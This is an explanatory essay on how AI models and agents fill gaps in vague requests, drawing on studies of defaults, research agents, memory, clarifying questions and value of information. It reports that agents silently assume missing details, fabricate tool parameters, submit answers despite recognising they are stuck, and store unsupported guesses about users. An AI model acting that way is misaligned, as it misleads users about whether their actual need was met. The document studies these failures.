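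These are skilled practitioners' descriptions of their own work, and observation of ordinary practice is less flattering. Nilsen (2004), in *The Library Visit Study*, analysed accounts by students who had taken their own questions to Canadian libraries. Staff asked at least one question about what the student needed in only 49% of 261 visits to a desk and 20% of 40 online exchanges. Staff who answered by email asked nothing. Nilsen didn't examine how vague the opening questions were, so some may have needed no clarification. But among students who said they would not return to the same member of staff, one underlying problem was that staff had taken their first statement at face value.

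Doctors also often cut short the start of a consultation. Medical Xpress (2018) reported research by Singh Ospina and colleagues in which patients had the chance to set out their concerns in only 36% of consultations. Doctors interrupted seven in ten of those patients, after an average of 11 seconds. Specialists allowed less time than primary care doctors, but Singh Ospina noted that specialists may already know from the referral why the patient has come. An AI agent that receives a one-line request usually has no such background information.

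People may also clarify in ways that a count of early questions would miss. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people's clarifying questions with those of language models. People seldom asked about ambiguous wording, and most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, for efficiency. When they did ask, they had often acted first and then checked whether the result was right. The models did not do this, although those trained to reason before answering asked more questions than the others. Acting first works well when a mistake is easy to undo and the other person is watching, but less well when the first thing that person sees is a finished report.

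None of this shows whether a professional given the same vague brief would do better than an agent. An engineer new to the project might also have left out the coordinates. *Buildrix* reports average scores of 84 for engineers and 78 for agents with clarified requests, but each engineer's score is for their own completed project. The engineers' 100% success rate was guaranteed, because Jiang and colleagues accepted a task only if the contributor's own result met every threshold. For a fair comparison, they would have to give the first request and files to a second engineer who had never seen the project, allow that engineer the same chance to ask questions as the agent, and score both results by the same rules.

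## How models fill gaps with defaults that may not fit the person

When a request leaves out details, a language model fills them in with what its training has made most likely, much as an engineer with a vague brief draws on experience of similar projects. If most of the quarterly reports in the training text cover January to March, a report on "the first quarter" will probably cover those months too. These choices are the model's defaults, and they can arise without anyone deliberately choosing them.

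### Where defaults come from

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, and in the process it picks up what people usually mean by a phrase. When it has no information about the person making a request, its interpretation reflects everyone who might have written the same words. In the earlier notation, p(θ | x) is an average over all those people.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), which tested how models handle ambiguity, lists some typical mistakes. Models chose the globally dominant meaning, such as the American version over the British one, or a film over a radio programme. They also answered about a first or latest win when the user had asked about the second. In some of these cases the user had specified the detail that the model got wrong, so a strong default can apparently override a request as well as fill a gap in it.

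Developers then adjust the model to suit people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters tend to favour familiar text, a tendency called typicality bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the narrower range of models' writing after such training partly to this bias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which, after preference training, models' answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test.

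Consistency is useful when a question has one correct answer, but it can hide a reasonable reading when a request has two. Suppose a model would interpret "quarter" as a calendar quarter 60% of the time and a fiscal quarter 40% of the time. If further training made each probability proportional to its fifth power, the model would choose the calendar quarter 88% of the time, although managers' intentions hadn't changed. A manager who asked again would probably get the same three months.

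Raters' preferences also affect a model's writing style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined five features that reward models can overvalue: length, list-like structure, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. It traced these biases partly to imbalances in the training data, which standard training can magnify. A model may therefore write a long quarterly report full of headings because raters liked that style elsewhere, even if this manager's director reads only the first paragraph.

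### Why the likeliest reading can be wrong for one person

Suppose 80 out of 100 managers who ask for a quarterly report mean calendar quarters. A model that can't tell which managers mean something else is right most often if it always chooses calendar quarters. But its average accuracy of 80% wouldn't show that the errors all fall on the same 20 managers. A retailer whose fiscal year starts in February, for example, would get the wrong months every quarter.

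Models also fill in a default location. *LUCid* (2026) tested questions whose answers depend on where the user lives, without telling the models where that was. Most answers assumed a Western setting, usually without acknowledging the uncertainty. *The Culture Within* (2026) found that models treated the norms of English-speaking countries as the default, so users elsewhere had to supply extra context. The gap was 22 to 26 percentage points when models wrote freely, but at most 11 points when they chose from a list of answers. The models could often pick the local norm from a list but didn't produce it when writing freely. A model may likewise be able to state that many retailers have unusual fiscal years and still write about January to March.

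### How often defaults meet unstated requirements

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models satisfy requirements that a prompt leaves out. The models gave travel advice, described products for a shop, and explained computer code. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, in rotating combinations, and programs or a language model checked the answers against the full list. They could then compare how often models met each requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

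In 41.1% of cases, each combining one requirement, one model and one prompt, the model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. A model that met a requirement 95% of the time did not count as having guessed it, so the 41.1% figure understates how often individual answers met unstated requirements. On average, accuracy was about 23 percentage points lower when the prompt left a requirement out.

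Models were best at guessing formatting requirements, which they met reliably in 70.7% of cases. They were worst at guessing conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances and which they met reliably in 22.9% of cases. A typical travel answer doesn't need a visa reminder, so a model that writes a typical answer will tend to leave it out. Similarly, a quarterly report needs to tell the bank if the company has broken the terms of its loan, but most reports have no such breach to mention.

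Defaults were also less stable than instructions. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to make its output easy to skim. Accuracy on unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as accuracy on stated ones. A company that liked the model's usual report layout but never wrote it down could lose it after an update.

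Stating every requirement as a precaution also caused problems. Models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt stated only one. When a prompt stated 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while avoiding formatting marks. The models also seemed to lose track of some requirements that had no obvious conflict.

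These losses, of about 14 and 19 points, are smaller than the average loss from leaving a requirement out. Stating more requirements therefore probably helped overall, though the comparison is rough because it combines different sets of models and prompts. Yang and colleagues also tried two automatic ways to improve prompts that stated 19 requirements. One repeatedly rewrote the prompt, using feedback on how many requirements the answers met, and raised accuracy by 5.8%. The other searched for the most useful requirements to state and left out the rest, which raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened prompts by 41% to 45%. Such a search is practical for a developer who will use a prompt thousands of times, but not for a manager who needs one report.

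The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably follow 19 instructions more reliably. A more lasting limitation is that the requirements did not come from the people who would use the answers. A language model proposed many of them, and the researchers kept those that at least one of three annotators considered important. The 41.1% therefore measures how well defaults match plausible wishes, and they could match any one person's wishes better or worse than that.

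### Research agents and incomplete questions

Defaults can have larger effects when a model chooses what to read as well as what to write. Deep research agents search the web, read documents and write long reports with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced UNDERSPEC-DR, a method for testing these agents on incomplete questions.

They began with three junior researchers, who used the agent DR Tulu for their own work over two weeks. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researcher revised the question and submitted it again until the answer was good enough. This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of them the final question contained information that the first had lacked. The missing information was mainly of three kinds, and some questions lacked more than one:

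- Scope, such as a period, place or population, was missing in 45% of the 176 pairs.
- Precise terminology was missing in 37%.
- Preferences about the answer, such as criteria or a format, were missing in 33%.

These percentages cover failed questions asked by only three people, so they don't show how often first questions are incomplete. The researcher may also have thought of some of the added details only after reading the first answer.

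Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. To test whether the rewritten questions were realistic, they rewrote the researchers' final questions in the same way and had another model try to distinguish them from the researchers' real first questions. It was right only 54% to 58% of the time.

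Three agents answered the complete and incomplete questions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. A judging model scored every answer against the needs expressed in the complete question. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Benchmark and agent | Complete question | Preferences removed | Scope removed | Terms made vague | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA: DR Tulu | 79.1 | 69.4 | 61.5 | 56.5 | 29.4 |
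| ResearchQA: GPT-5.4 | 61.0 | 49.6 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 21.5 |
| ResearchQA: Tongyi | 84.0 | 76.3 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 33.4 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: DR Tulu | 47.7 | 50.4 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 30.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: GPT-5.4 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 48.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
| ScholarQA-Bench: Tongyi | 43.8 | 41.4 | 35.7 | 39.5 | 20.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench: DR Tulu | 45.7 | 44.1 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 25.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench: GPT-5.4 | 39.1 | 38.7 | 35.9 | 32.5 | 21.4 |
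| DeepResearch Bench: Tongyi | 43.1 | 42.3 | 39.0 | 35.0 | 25.9 |

Removing all three kinds of information lowered scores by between 26% and 65%. Missing scope and vague terms generally lowered scores more than missing preferences did. The agents with stronger research abilities lost more points, which Wen and colleagues suggest shows that they were more sensitive to missing information. But those agents also started with higher scores, and on ResearchQA all three agents lost a similar share of their original score, between 60% and 65%.

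One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. When the rewritten question omitted the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 83 to 42. That answer was reasonable for the shorter question but would be of little use to a surgeon asking about bleeding after a tonsillectomy.

Some of the lost points were unavoidable. The vaguer version of another question replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus". No agent could have known which species the user meant, and DR Tulu's score fell from 75 to 25. In the version with all three kinds of information missing, the rewriting model had instructions to remove all the important details. The low scores in the last column show how much those details matter, but they aren't evidence that the agents guessed badly.

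The quality of the citations hardly changed. With everything removed, the share of cited documents that supported the claims went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, and neither change was statistically significant. The citations weren't especially reliable to begin with, and they were about as reliable in reports that missed the user's need, so even a careful check of them would reveal little about whether the agent had researched the right question. Wen and colleagues conclude that incomplete questions don't lead to more hallucination (invented claims), though this test covered only claims with citations.

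They also checked whether each word in the agents' search queries came from the user's question, an earlier search, or a document the agent had retrieved. Words from none of these sources probably came from the model's own knowledge. When questions were incomplete, fewer search words came from the user and more came from the model.

Part of this shift follows automatically from the method. If an agent searches for "tonsillectomy" after the word has been removed from the question, the word now counts as the model's own. The other changes are better evidence that the agents lost direction. With everything removed, they switched between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less often. They found more new documents, but didn't take more of their later search terms from those documents. The agents also seldom asked for the missing details, so their own expectations largely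 determined what they researched.

The study left out commercial research products that don't reveal their searches, and DR Tulu and Tongyi are fairly small models. Newer agents may recover more of the missing information, but they still can't tell which fungus a user means if the request doesn't name it.

### When a default is good enough

Many gaps do no harm. Wen and colleagues removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how the drug methotrexate treats eczema. The agent DR Tulu discussed severe cases anyway and received full marks for both versions. When the researchers replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with vaguer terms in a chemistry question, the agent's score rose from 59 to 84. It still covered the original materials and also discussed alternatives.

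Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when those requirements were missing from the test prompt. Much of what developers write may therefore be unnecessary, and removing it can make the remaining instructions easier to follow. Conventions also help the reader. A bank employee who reads many quarterly reports may prefer a standard layout to one that reflects the manager's personal taste.

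Whether to rely on a default depends on how often it is wrong and how much trouble a mistake causes. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing chart colours the manager dislikes, and changing them takes a minute. The average time lost is about 20 seconds, so describing the colours in the request is hardly worth the effort. If the model has a 20% chance of using the calendar quarter when the manager means the fiscal one, and redoing the report takes two hours, the average loss is 24 minutes, so it is worth taking a second to add the word "fiscal" to the request.

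The calculation assumes that the manager knows which choices are open and will notice a wrong one. This is more likely when the choice is about colours than when it is about quarters.

### Memory and user profiles

If the usual reading doesn't suit someone, one remedy is to give the model information about them. A memory system stores parts of past conversations and adds relevant ones to later requests. A profile summarises the person's role and tastes, and learned preferences are general rules drawn from their past choices. All of these replace p(θ | x) with p(θ | x, h), where h is the person's history. For the retailer, a saved fiscal year start date would settle which months to cover.

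Programmers have the same problem with the word "normalize". It can mean rescaling numbers to run from 0 to 1, or expressing each as its distance from the average in standard deviations. The code runs either way, so a wrong guess produces no error message. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code*, tested whether models could learn a user's habitual meanings. They created simulated users who always left out the same kinds of information, and gave models five completed sessions with a user before a new request.

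Claude Opus 4.8 solved 24.3% of the new tasks in its first response when it had no history and 60.3% when it did. Its success rate within eight turns rose only from 88.0% to 90.0%. History mainly saved time, because the model could usually reach the right answer without it by asking questions or trying again.

Much of the gain from past sessions had little to do with the particular user. GPT-5.5's first-response success rose from 2.3% to 29.0% with other users' histories, and to 31.0% with the user's own. Part of the reason may be that seeing completed sessions led the model to write code immediately, since a question in the first response counted against it. GLM-5.2 benefited more from the user's own history, succeeding 46.7% of the time with it and 34.7% with other users' histories. The simulated users never changed their habits, which makes memory look more useful than it would be with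 real people.

Real programming sessions gave weaker results. In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) used 206 sessions from 13 developers to write a set of personal instructions for each developer's agent. They tested the instructions on held-back sessions, with a language model playing the developer. Only one of eight comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement. In a further test, agents scored 65.3 out of 100 with no added instructions, 67.6 with the developer's own, 67.8 with another developer's, and 68.4 with general instructions drawn from everyone. There is too little data to read much into the small differences between the last three scores, but they give no sign that the improvement came from the personal details.

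Studies in which people used memory systems themselves have had mixed results. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), 19 people solved problems with an agent over three sessions. By the third, coding conversations took a median of 6 turns with memory and 10 without, and satisfaction had increased. In *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026), 40 people talked to an AI diary companion for four months. Each session had one of seven levels of memory, chosen at random. Across these levels, the system could answer between 19.7% and 70.1% of questions about past conversations, but users' satisfaction hardly differed.

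Even the lowest level in that experiment included a summary of earlier conversations, so the result suggests that a larger memory added little to a good summary, not that memory is useless. The system also seldom used what it had stored. With the whole history available, it correctly answered 78.8% of direct questions about moments that users had referred to, but mentioned only 7.9% of those facts in its natural replies. A diary companion is also very different from an agent preparing a report, because one missing fact can make a report useless.

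*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tests fit most directly. For questions from their own ChatGPT histories, 87 participants compared answers generated with and without their personal memories. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9%, and otherwise had no clear preference. When the researchers told models to personalise wherever possible, preference for memory fell to 34.6%. Participants more often preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it.

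An automatic judge chose the answer written with memory 67.2% of the time, while people shown the same pairs of answers chose it 45.0% of the time. A developer who relied on such a judge would probably conclude that personalisation worked better than it did. The researchers had selected pairs in which memory made a large difference, so the percentages don't apply to everyday use.

### Wrong conclusions about the user

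Stored information can mislead a model when it doesn't apply to the current request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. When a stored preference was irrelevant, people correctly ignored it 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. The smallest model tested did worst, which doesn't fit Feng and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are worse at this, although GPT-5 did do worse than GPT-4.1. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

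A model may also infer things that the user never said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes what a system remembers from what it infers. Someone who asks for help with an email requesting sick leave may not have described their job, their health or their relationship with their manager, but a model can make plausible guesses about all three. If the system saves those guesses as facts, they can affect later work.

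Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured unsupported guesses by giving 12 models three facts about an invented person and asking for personalised writing. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the person lacked adequate support in those facts. The rate was 27% on the task that best allowed models to rely on the facts and 59% on the one that required the most imagination. One task was to describe the person's apartment, which would require anyone to invent details. In a follow-up test of memory, most models steadily added guesses to the stored profile, but the test involved only two invented people and the models were instructed to keep existing entries.

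Personalising an answer can make it fit the user less well than a generic one. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on 10 tasks with simulated users. In 29.0% of the combinations of model and task, attempts to personalise matched the user's preferences less well than a generic answer did. More user history doesn't necessarily solve this. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate mobile phones, found that a longer history helped agents infer preferences and avoid unnecessary questions, but didn't help them recognise what was still unsettled.

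In professional work, facts about an organisation are probably safer to store than conclusions about a person's tastes. A company seldom changes the start of its fiscal year, and a manager can easily confirm the date. But a manager who asked for a one-page report before a holiday may want ten pages next quarter, which would make a stored preference for short reports wrong. Users interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained of inaccurate memories and memories applied in the wrong context, and some wanted to edit the entries themselves. If the system showed which conversation an entry came from, the manager could see that "prefers short reports" was based on a single request.

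## Why models notice ambiguity and still go ahead

An agent with no record of a company's fiscal year can ask the manager which quarter the report should cover, but agents seldom do. Some don't detect that the request leaves the period open, while others detect it and write the report anyway. Better detection would help an agent that never considered fiscal quarters, but not one that considered them and chose January to March without telling the manager. The finished report looks the same in both cases, so researchers tell them apart by questioning models about requests, reading their reasoning or examining their internal activity.

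### Judging a question and answering it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared how ten models judged questions with how they answered them. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. One ambiguous example they give is "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?", which has different answers in the United States and Britain.

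In one test, each model received a definition of ambiguity and had to label the question. In another, it only had to answer the question, and a judging model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question. The table gives percentages for the 575 ambiguous questions and the 425 clear ones.

| Model | Labelled ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Labelled ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
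|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

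On average, the models labelled 62% of the ambiguous questions correctly but asked for clarification on only 1.2% of them. They also almost never refused to answer.

The 62% overstates what the models recognised, because they also labelled 49% of the clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5 14B gave that label to both kinds about equally often, so its labels were almost no help in telling them apart. The models may have overused the label because the definition covered any question that could refer to different entities, periods or contexts, as most questions can. The difference of about 12 percentage points is a fairer measure of how well the models distinguished the two kinds, and it is still ten times the rate at which they asked for clarification.

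The answering test may also exaggerate the problem because the judging model had no separate category for replies that gave both the American and the British dates. A reply that handled the ambiguity well could therefore count as a plain answer. The models are old, and it is unclear which Claude models were tested, because the main text names version 3.5 and an appendix table lists version 4.5.

Su and Cardie repeated both tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked them for 0.3% of ambiguous questions, down from 2.3%. Some models also became less likely to recognise ambiguity. GPT-4o labelled 62.4% of the ambiguous questions correctly with passages, down from 80.3%, though GPT-4 and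 Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A passage that gives the American start date fully answers one reading of the question, but it may not mention that a British version exists. A sales table could have the same effect in office work. An agent that finds complete figures for January to March could write a report from them even though the user meant a different period.

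### Signals inside the model

Some models appear to register ambiguity before they write anything. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of three small open models as they read questions. The probe distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and a few neurons, sometimes only one, carried much of the signal. When the researchers altered those neurons' activity, the models shifted from answering ambiguous questions towards declining or asking for clarification. The probe's task may have been fairly easy, because the clear questions included details, such as a time or place, that the ambiguous ones lacked. The probe could have detected those details rather than ambiguity itself.

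*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) found a similar gap for questions with no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models, a single pattern of internal activity separated impossible maths and coding questions from possible ones. It correctly ranked a pair containing one of each about 94% of the time. But this pattern was almost unrelated to the one that leads models to refuse harmful requests. Their similarity averaged 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Du and Hu conclude that the models represent the impossibility, but that the signal doesn't feed into their trained refusals.

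This evidence from impossible requests bears only indirectly on ambiguity, since an ambiguous request has several good answers and an impossible one has none. It still complicates the idea that later training teaches models to hide what they know, because the two patterns were already largely separate before instruction training. That training probably failed to connect them rather than breaking an existing connection.

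### Detection and action in recent agents

Missing information is harder for agents to detect than ambiguity. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) notes that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, but one with missing information can look complete.

Wen and colleagues checked whether their research agents noticed that questions were incomplete. When scope, terminology and preferences were all missing from a question, GPT-5.4 asked the user for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption in 8% to 33%, and showed no sign of noticing in 55% to 74%. When only one kind of information was missing, it asked in fewer than 10% of runs. Tongyi DeepResearch almost never asked. These figures come from the agents' written reasoning and answers, so some agents may have noticed a gap without mentioning it.

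In three of four comparisons, runs where the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs where it showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Agents probably noticed the worst gaps most often, and those were the hardest to fill, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful. A user who reads "I have assumed calendar quarters" can also correct the mistake immediately, a benefit which the scores don't measure.

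Trinh and colleagues gave every agent a tool for asking questions and found that models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4's questions covered 22.7% of the gaps, while Claude Opus 4.6's covered 61%. A language model then sorted the failures by cause. The GPT models mostly acted confidently on mistaken beliefs, which suggests they hadn't detected the gaps. Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, as it did in 45% of the failures in one of the three categories.

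On programming tasks, no model asked about even half of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues think this is because general engineering practice suggests a plausible way to fill almost any gap, so models don't recognise that something is missing. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values. Silent assumptions like this were the most common failure when the agent had a single turn. Some agents recognised a problem but asked only "Can you provide more details?", which was too general to get a useful reply.

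### How training can favour a guess

One likely cause is preference training in which raters compare pairs of replies. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) set out this argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. A rater who sees an underspecified request doesn't know what the user wanted. A full answer looks helpful, especially if it matches the rater's own reading. A clarifying question has no visible benefit, because the rater never sees the user's reply or the better answer that follows. Training on such ratings makes models more likely to answer immediately.

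In the earlier example, there is a 0.6 chance that the manager means calendar quarters, and the right report is worth 1 and the wrong one 0.1. A rater compares a finished calendar-quarter report with a reply that asks which kind of quarter the manager means. Suppose the rater gives the question 0.2 for being sensible, and having to answer it lowers the value to the manager by 0.05.

| First reply | Rater's immediate score | Final value if the manager means calendar quarters | Final value if the manager means fiscal quarters | Average final value |
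|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar report | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Question, then the right report | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Training on the immediate scores would teach the model to write the calendar report, while training on the final values would teach it to ask. A rater who also assumed calendar quarters would favour the report even more strongly, giving it a full 1. But scoring the whole exchange doesn't always favour a question. If 95% of managers meant calendar quarters, writing the calendar report without asking would have an average value of 0.955, slightly higher than asking.

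Herlihy and colleagues found the same pattern with simulated users who wanted film recommendations but did not state all their preferences. They scored each recommendation by the share of the user's preferences it satisfied. Asking a question scored nothing in the first turn, but by the second turn it led to better recommendations than answering immediately, especially when the request had revealed at most one preference. By default, GPT-4 usually answered immediately. It did the same with real requests from a public collection of conversations, and about 24% of those requests lacked something important.

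*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) turned the argument into a training method. When the model asks a question, each rater answers it and sees the final answer before judging the model's first reply. The reply that satisfies the most raters wins, and a direct answer wins ties, which discourages needless questions. The researchers simulated the raters, trained three small open models, and tested the models on AmbigQA. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well the models' answers matched the ones that different users expected.

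| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with single replies scored | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, with whole exchanges scored | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with whole exchanges scored | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Scoring whole exchanges clearly taught the models to ask more useful questions than scoring single replies did. The evidence that it taught them when to ask is much weaker. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask or answer directly agreed with people's labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for choosing at random. It was somewhat better at recognising when its direct answer would be correct.

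Part of the gain may also come from hints from GPT-4, which played the user and knew the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possibilities without stating it. Asking for clarification raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on clear questions, where there was nothing to clarify.

Both teams conjecture that single-reply rating discouraged commercial models from asking questions, but neither examined those models' rating data. Their experiments show only that such ratings could have this effect.

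### Rewards and tool calls in agents

Training on tasks that a program checks can discourage questions even more strongly. If the training environment has no user to reply, an agent that guesses the missing detail succeeds with probability p and earns an average reward of p, while one that stops to ask earns 0. Guessing earns more, however small p is. Trinh and colleagues similarly criticize benchmarks for giving a lucky guess the same score as work by an agent that would have asked.

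They also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with a different reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of gaps it had uncovered. After training, it asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of details to check. However, each field had only 30 test tasks.

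Tool calls give agents another reason to guess. A weather service, for example, needs a location, which a request for "today's weather" doesn't include. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that agents often invented such missing values. They had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for real online services. Of the requests with problems, 56% lacked essential information, 17% contained errors, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could refer to more than one thing.

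The researchers then wrote faulty requests of these four types for a benchmark called Noisy ToolBench, published in final form in 2025. They tested agents with ordinary instructions and with an added instruction to check before each call whether the user had supplied everything the tool needed. The table shows the results for missing information.

| Model | Asked the expected question | With the added instruction | Made the correct tool calls | With the added instruction |
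|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |

Wang and colleagues blame next-token prediction, since a model trained to continue text tends to fill an empty field with something likely. This is plausible, but they did not test it against other causes. The low rates for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, could also result from training that rewards finished tasks. But in the earlier comparison of people's and models' clarifying questions, reasoning models asked more than other models. Asking also solved only part of the problem, since the added instruction made GPT-4o ask the right question far more often but raised its rate of correct tool calls by only 10 percentage points.

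### Users, products and instructions

Developers may have good reasons to discourage questions, because questions interrupt users and some people will leave instead of answering. Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users always cooperated, though they cite studies of search engines in which people engaged with clarifying questions. Volunteers who tried Wang and colleagues' question-asking agent rated it 4.2 out of 5, but the researchers had chosen people who were proficient with language models. Users' dislike of questions could explain why models ask so few, but it explains less well why the models in Su and Cardie's test asked for clarification on 0.9% of the clear questions and 1.2% of the ambiguous ones. A model that asks few questions should save them for requests that need them.

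The product around the model may matter more. DR Tulu, one of Wen and colleagues' research agents, doesn't support follow-up messages, so a user couldn't answer its questions. Huang and colleagues found that the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models, which training alone can't explain. Still, a way to ask is not enough. GPT-5.4 had one in Trinh and colleagues' test but covered few of the gaps.

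Instructions can change the rate greatly, as they did for o3-mini, but the wording matters. When Herlihy and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider whether it had enough information, its replies hardly changed. When they told it to ask about important factors that the user hadn't specified, it asked many more questions about vague requests and still answered complete ones directly.

These results suggest that developers can correct much of models' failure to ask, at least when the missing information is easy to identify. In Noisy ToolBench, each tool's description lists the information it needs, so an agent can check the list to see what is missing. A request for "the quarterly report" comes with no such list, so an agent would have to think of fiscal quarters before it could ask about them.

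## When a clarifying question is worth asking

An agent that has thought of fiscal quarters still has to decide whether to ask the manager about them. A question takes up the manager's time and can delay the work, so it is worth asking only if the answer is likely to improve the report enough to justify the time and delay. The expected improvement is the question's value of information, a concept decision theorists developed in the 1960s.

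### The calculation

Value of information is the expected worth of acting after learning the intent, minus the expected worth of the best action now. In the earlier notation:

value of information = Σ p(θ | x) × max U(y, θ) − max Σ p(θ | x) × U(y, θ)

Here "max" means choosing the output y with the highest value. In the first term, the agent knows the intent and chooses the best output for it. In the second, it has to choose one output without knowing the intent.

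Suppose a correct report is worth 100 points and a wrong one is worth 0. With the earlier chances of 60% for calendar quarters and 40% for fiscal quarters, the agent's best guess is worth 60 points on average. An answer would guarantee the right report, so asking gains 40 points. If the chances are 95% and 5%, the best guess is worth 95 points and asking gains only 5. If answering is as bad for the manager as losing 8 points, the question is worth asking in the first case but not in the second.

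Whether a question is worth asking depends on the agent's confidence, the stakes, and whether the answer would change the result. If a correct report were worth 1,000 because a loan depended on it, a 5% chance of error would mean an average loss of 50, and the same question would be worth asking. But if the company's fiscal year starts in January, both readings lead to the same report and the answer is worth nothing. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, applies this idea by collecting many possible questions and keeping only those whose answers would change the code.

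The manager may also be unable to answer. If the chance of a useful reply is only 50%, asking in the 60/40 case gains 20 instead of 40, which is still more than the 8 lost by asking. Asking is no longer worthwhile if the chance is below 20%.

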